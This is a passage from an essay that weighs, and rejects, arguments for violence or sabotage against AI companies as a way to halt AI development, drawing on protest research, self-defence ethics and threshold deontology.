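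Some movements may turn to violence because their chances are already poor. Suppose that easy struggles succeed 60% of the time and hard ones 10%, whatever the tactics, and that 86% of the nonviolent campaigns but only 32% of the violent ones were easy struggles. Their success rates would then be 53% and 26%, even though violence made no difference. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for such differences, but no statistical comparison can rule them out. Their cases were also mass movements against governments, which are a poor match for one person attacking a company.

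Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) examined 28 groups that the United States had listed as foreign terrorist organisations, and found that they had achieved 3 of their 42 policy aims, or about 7%. The groups that mainly attacked civilians consistently failed. Abrahms's explanation is that people infer an attacker's aims from the damage he does, so they conclude that he wants to destroy their society and see no point in making concessions. By the same reasoning, people will not believe an AI campaigner who says he wants to save humanity but tries to burn people to death.

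Experiments on public opinion are less discouraging for militants. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the radical group used extreme tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

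These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Abrahms measured whether violent groups got what they wanted, while the experiments measured how people felt about a separate, peaceful group just after reading a description. The experiments did not test whether a government changed its policy, or what happens when opponents spend weeks telling the public that the two groups are the same. The contrast helps moderates only if the public sees the groups as separate. After the attack on Altman's home, commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist" although he had no role in the group.

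A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had reviewed the research on protests and gave rough levels of confidence in the conclusions.

| Claim | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|
| Peaceful protests probably work | 90% |
| Violent protests probably do not work | 80% |
| Violent protests backfire | 40% |

Another reader reasonably objected that violent groups that win can hide what they did or intimidate people into calling it something else, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works. The same reader pointed out that several members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, later got prestigious university posts. A third reader replied that these successful careers don't show that the violence advanced the group's political aims.

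The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than Yudkowsky's. Violence usually fails, but it is uncertain how often it also damages the cause. This uncertainty does little to justify a desperate plan, because the plan's chance of success is so small that even slight damage could outweigh it. All of this research also concerns movements with aims that a single government could grant, whereas a halt to AI needs many governments to agree.

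Earlier attacks on technology offer another rough comparison. *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence, describes how Theodore Kaczynski sent bombs to computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives over 17 years. The bombs killed and injured people but did not stop work in computing or genetics.

### Conditions on defensive harm

Someone who believes that AI developers are about to kill everyone may see an attack as self-defence. Philosophers who write about self-defence and war usually set four conditions for justified harm. The target must be liable, meaning that their own conduct has removed their usual right not to suffer the harm. The harm must be necessary to avert the threat and proportionate to what it averts. The attack must have a reasonable prospect of success.

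It is debatable whether the people who run AI companies are liable to defensive harm. In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan argues that people can become liable by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, even if they mean well. On this view, an executive who knowingly exposes the world to a serious risk is still responsible for it, even if they hope for a good outcome. But many developers sincerely believe they are making AI safer than their rivals would, each contributes only part of the danger, and informed people disagree about how large the danger is. A person acting alone is poorly placed to judge these questions well enough to justify violence.

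Whether or not executives are liable to attack, guards, relatives, neighbours and firefighters have done nothing to lose their protection, and attackers can rarely be sure that none of them will be hurt. Altman posted a photo of his family in response to the attack on his home, and prosecutors allege that the man accused of it also tried to kill a security guard.

To meet the necessity condition, an attacker has to show that no less harmful course would work as well. The lawful campaign for a worldwide halt has poor odds, but violence could be necessary only if its odds were better. To match even a 1% chance of a twenty-year halt in the same model, a violent act would have to be certain to gain about two months and could not reduce the chance of the halt.

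Proportionality restrains the attacker much less. If an act would save eight billion people, almost any harm would be small in comparison, and even a one-in-a-million chance of saving them is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. That is why the argument for violence feels so powerful to someone who accepts the danger. But the same eight billion lives count against the act if it makes extinction more likely.

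### A reasonable prospect of success

The permission to harm an attacker comes from the need to stop the attack. If the harm cannot stop it, the defender adds to the suffering and protects nobody. McMahan draws a similar conclusion about liability, which he distinguishes from deserving punishment. He argues that people are liable to defensive harm only where it would serve to prevent the wrong. An admittedly hopeless plan therefore lacks this permission, and its targets may not be liable to the harm either. An attack on an AI company could do the damage intended and still lack this permission, because other developers would carry on with the work.

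It is harder to say why a small chance of success should not be enough. In *On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense* (2008), Daniel Statman considers victims who fight back even though they cannot stop their attackers. Most people think these victims are entitled to fight back, although they fail the success condition. Statman argues that they are defending their honour, which they can do even when they cannot save themselves.

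A person who expects AI to kill everyone might say the same, and prefer to die fighting. But a victim who fights back alone endangers only herself and her assailants, while someone who attacks an AI company endangers bystanders and risks the survival of eight billion other people, most of whom would not agree to it. They have as much at stake as that person does, and no one is entitled to reduce other people's chances of survival for the sake of honour.

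The odds of success that the condition requires therefore depend on whom failure would harm. A plan with a 1% chance of success might pass if its failure would harm only people who are liable. The more failure would harm others, the better the odds need to be, and with AI that harm could include losing the best remaining hope of a lawful halt.

### Threshold deontology

Many deontologists allow exceptions to moral rules in extreme cases. Under threshold deontology, a rule holds until breaking it would prevent a large enough catastrophe. For example, it might be wrong to kill one person to save five but permissible to kill one to save a million. Human extinction would be far above any such threshold, so the theory seems to excuse a desperate person who breaks a moral rule to prevent it.

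The threshold applies to the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, so it is not enough that an enormous harm is coming. Yudkowsky makes the same point informally when he asks why anyone would break their deontology if doing so is not even going to save the world.

A defender of the plan can reply that even its small chance of saving billions of people is worth a great deal. How much this reply helps depends on how the theory treats risk. A strict version permits breaking the rule only when doing so is practically certain to prevent the catastrophe, which rules out every long shot. A more permissive version counts the expected number of lives saved. Suppose the threshold is a million lives and a violent act has a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving eight billion people who would otherwise die. The act would save 1.6 million lives in expectation, which is above the threshold.

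Suppose the act also has a 1 in 4,000 chance of dooming a world that would otherwise survive, perhaps by discrediting the campaign for a treaty. The expected loss from this is 2 million lives, so on balance the act is expected to lose 400,000. The permissive version then forbids it both because it breaks the rule and because it makes the catastrophe more likely.

### Deterrence and self-defence without recourse

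The most serious dissent is that attacks might work mainly by frightening people. One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suggested an attacker might reason that people build AI for money and prestige but do not want to die for it, so visible violence would make the work less attractive. If this were true, the objection that others would replace the people attacked would be weaker, because the potential replacements would be frightened too.

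Fear of attack might well persuade some people to leave the field, but those who worry most about safety would probably leave first, as with peaceful appeals to researchers. The companies that remained would have good reasons to become more secretive and to seek government protection. Secrecy and protection would make it harder for outsiders to inspect their systems or for governments to agree on a halt. Developers in countries beyond the attackers' reach would have no reason to stop. No one has tested these predictions for AI, but American officials treated even an attack that hurt nobody as domestic terrorism.

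A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* complained that the essay considers attacks on researchers but not on property. Destroying property is less wrong than killing, and someone who could be sure of hurting nobody would avoid the worst moral objections. Even then, owners can rebuild and improve their security, rivals can continue in the meantime, and the public is unlikely to distinguish carefully between sabotage and terrorism when deciding whom to trust.

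Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay defended resistance on principle. This reader argued that states can suppress the ways people would otherwise hold the powerful to account, and that people left without recourse will try to defend themselves. In the reader's view, we should not even hope that sane and thoughtful people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

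Force may be right in some tyrannies, where people have no other recourse. People worried about AI in 2026 could publish, protest, sue, stand for office and meet members of Congress. They had these options even though their efforts might fail. Even people with no other recourse need some reason to think that force would protect them.

These objections would not apply if somebody knew for certain that a single violent act was the only way to prevent extinction and that it would work. Perhaps the act would then be justified. But no real person has this knowledge about AI, and people who are desperate or ill are especially likely to believe that they have it.
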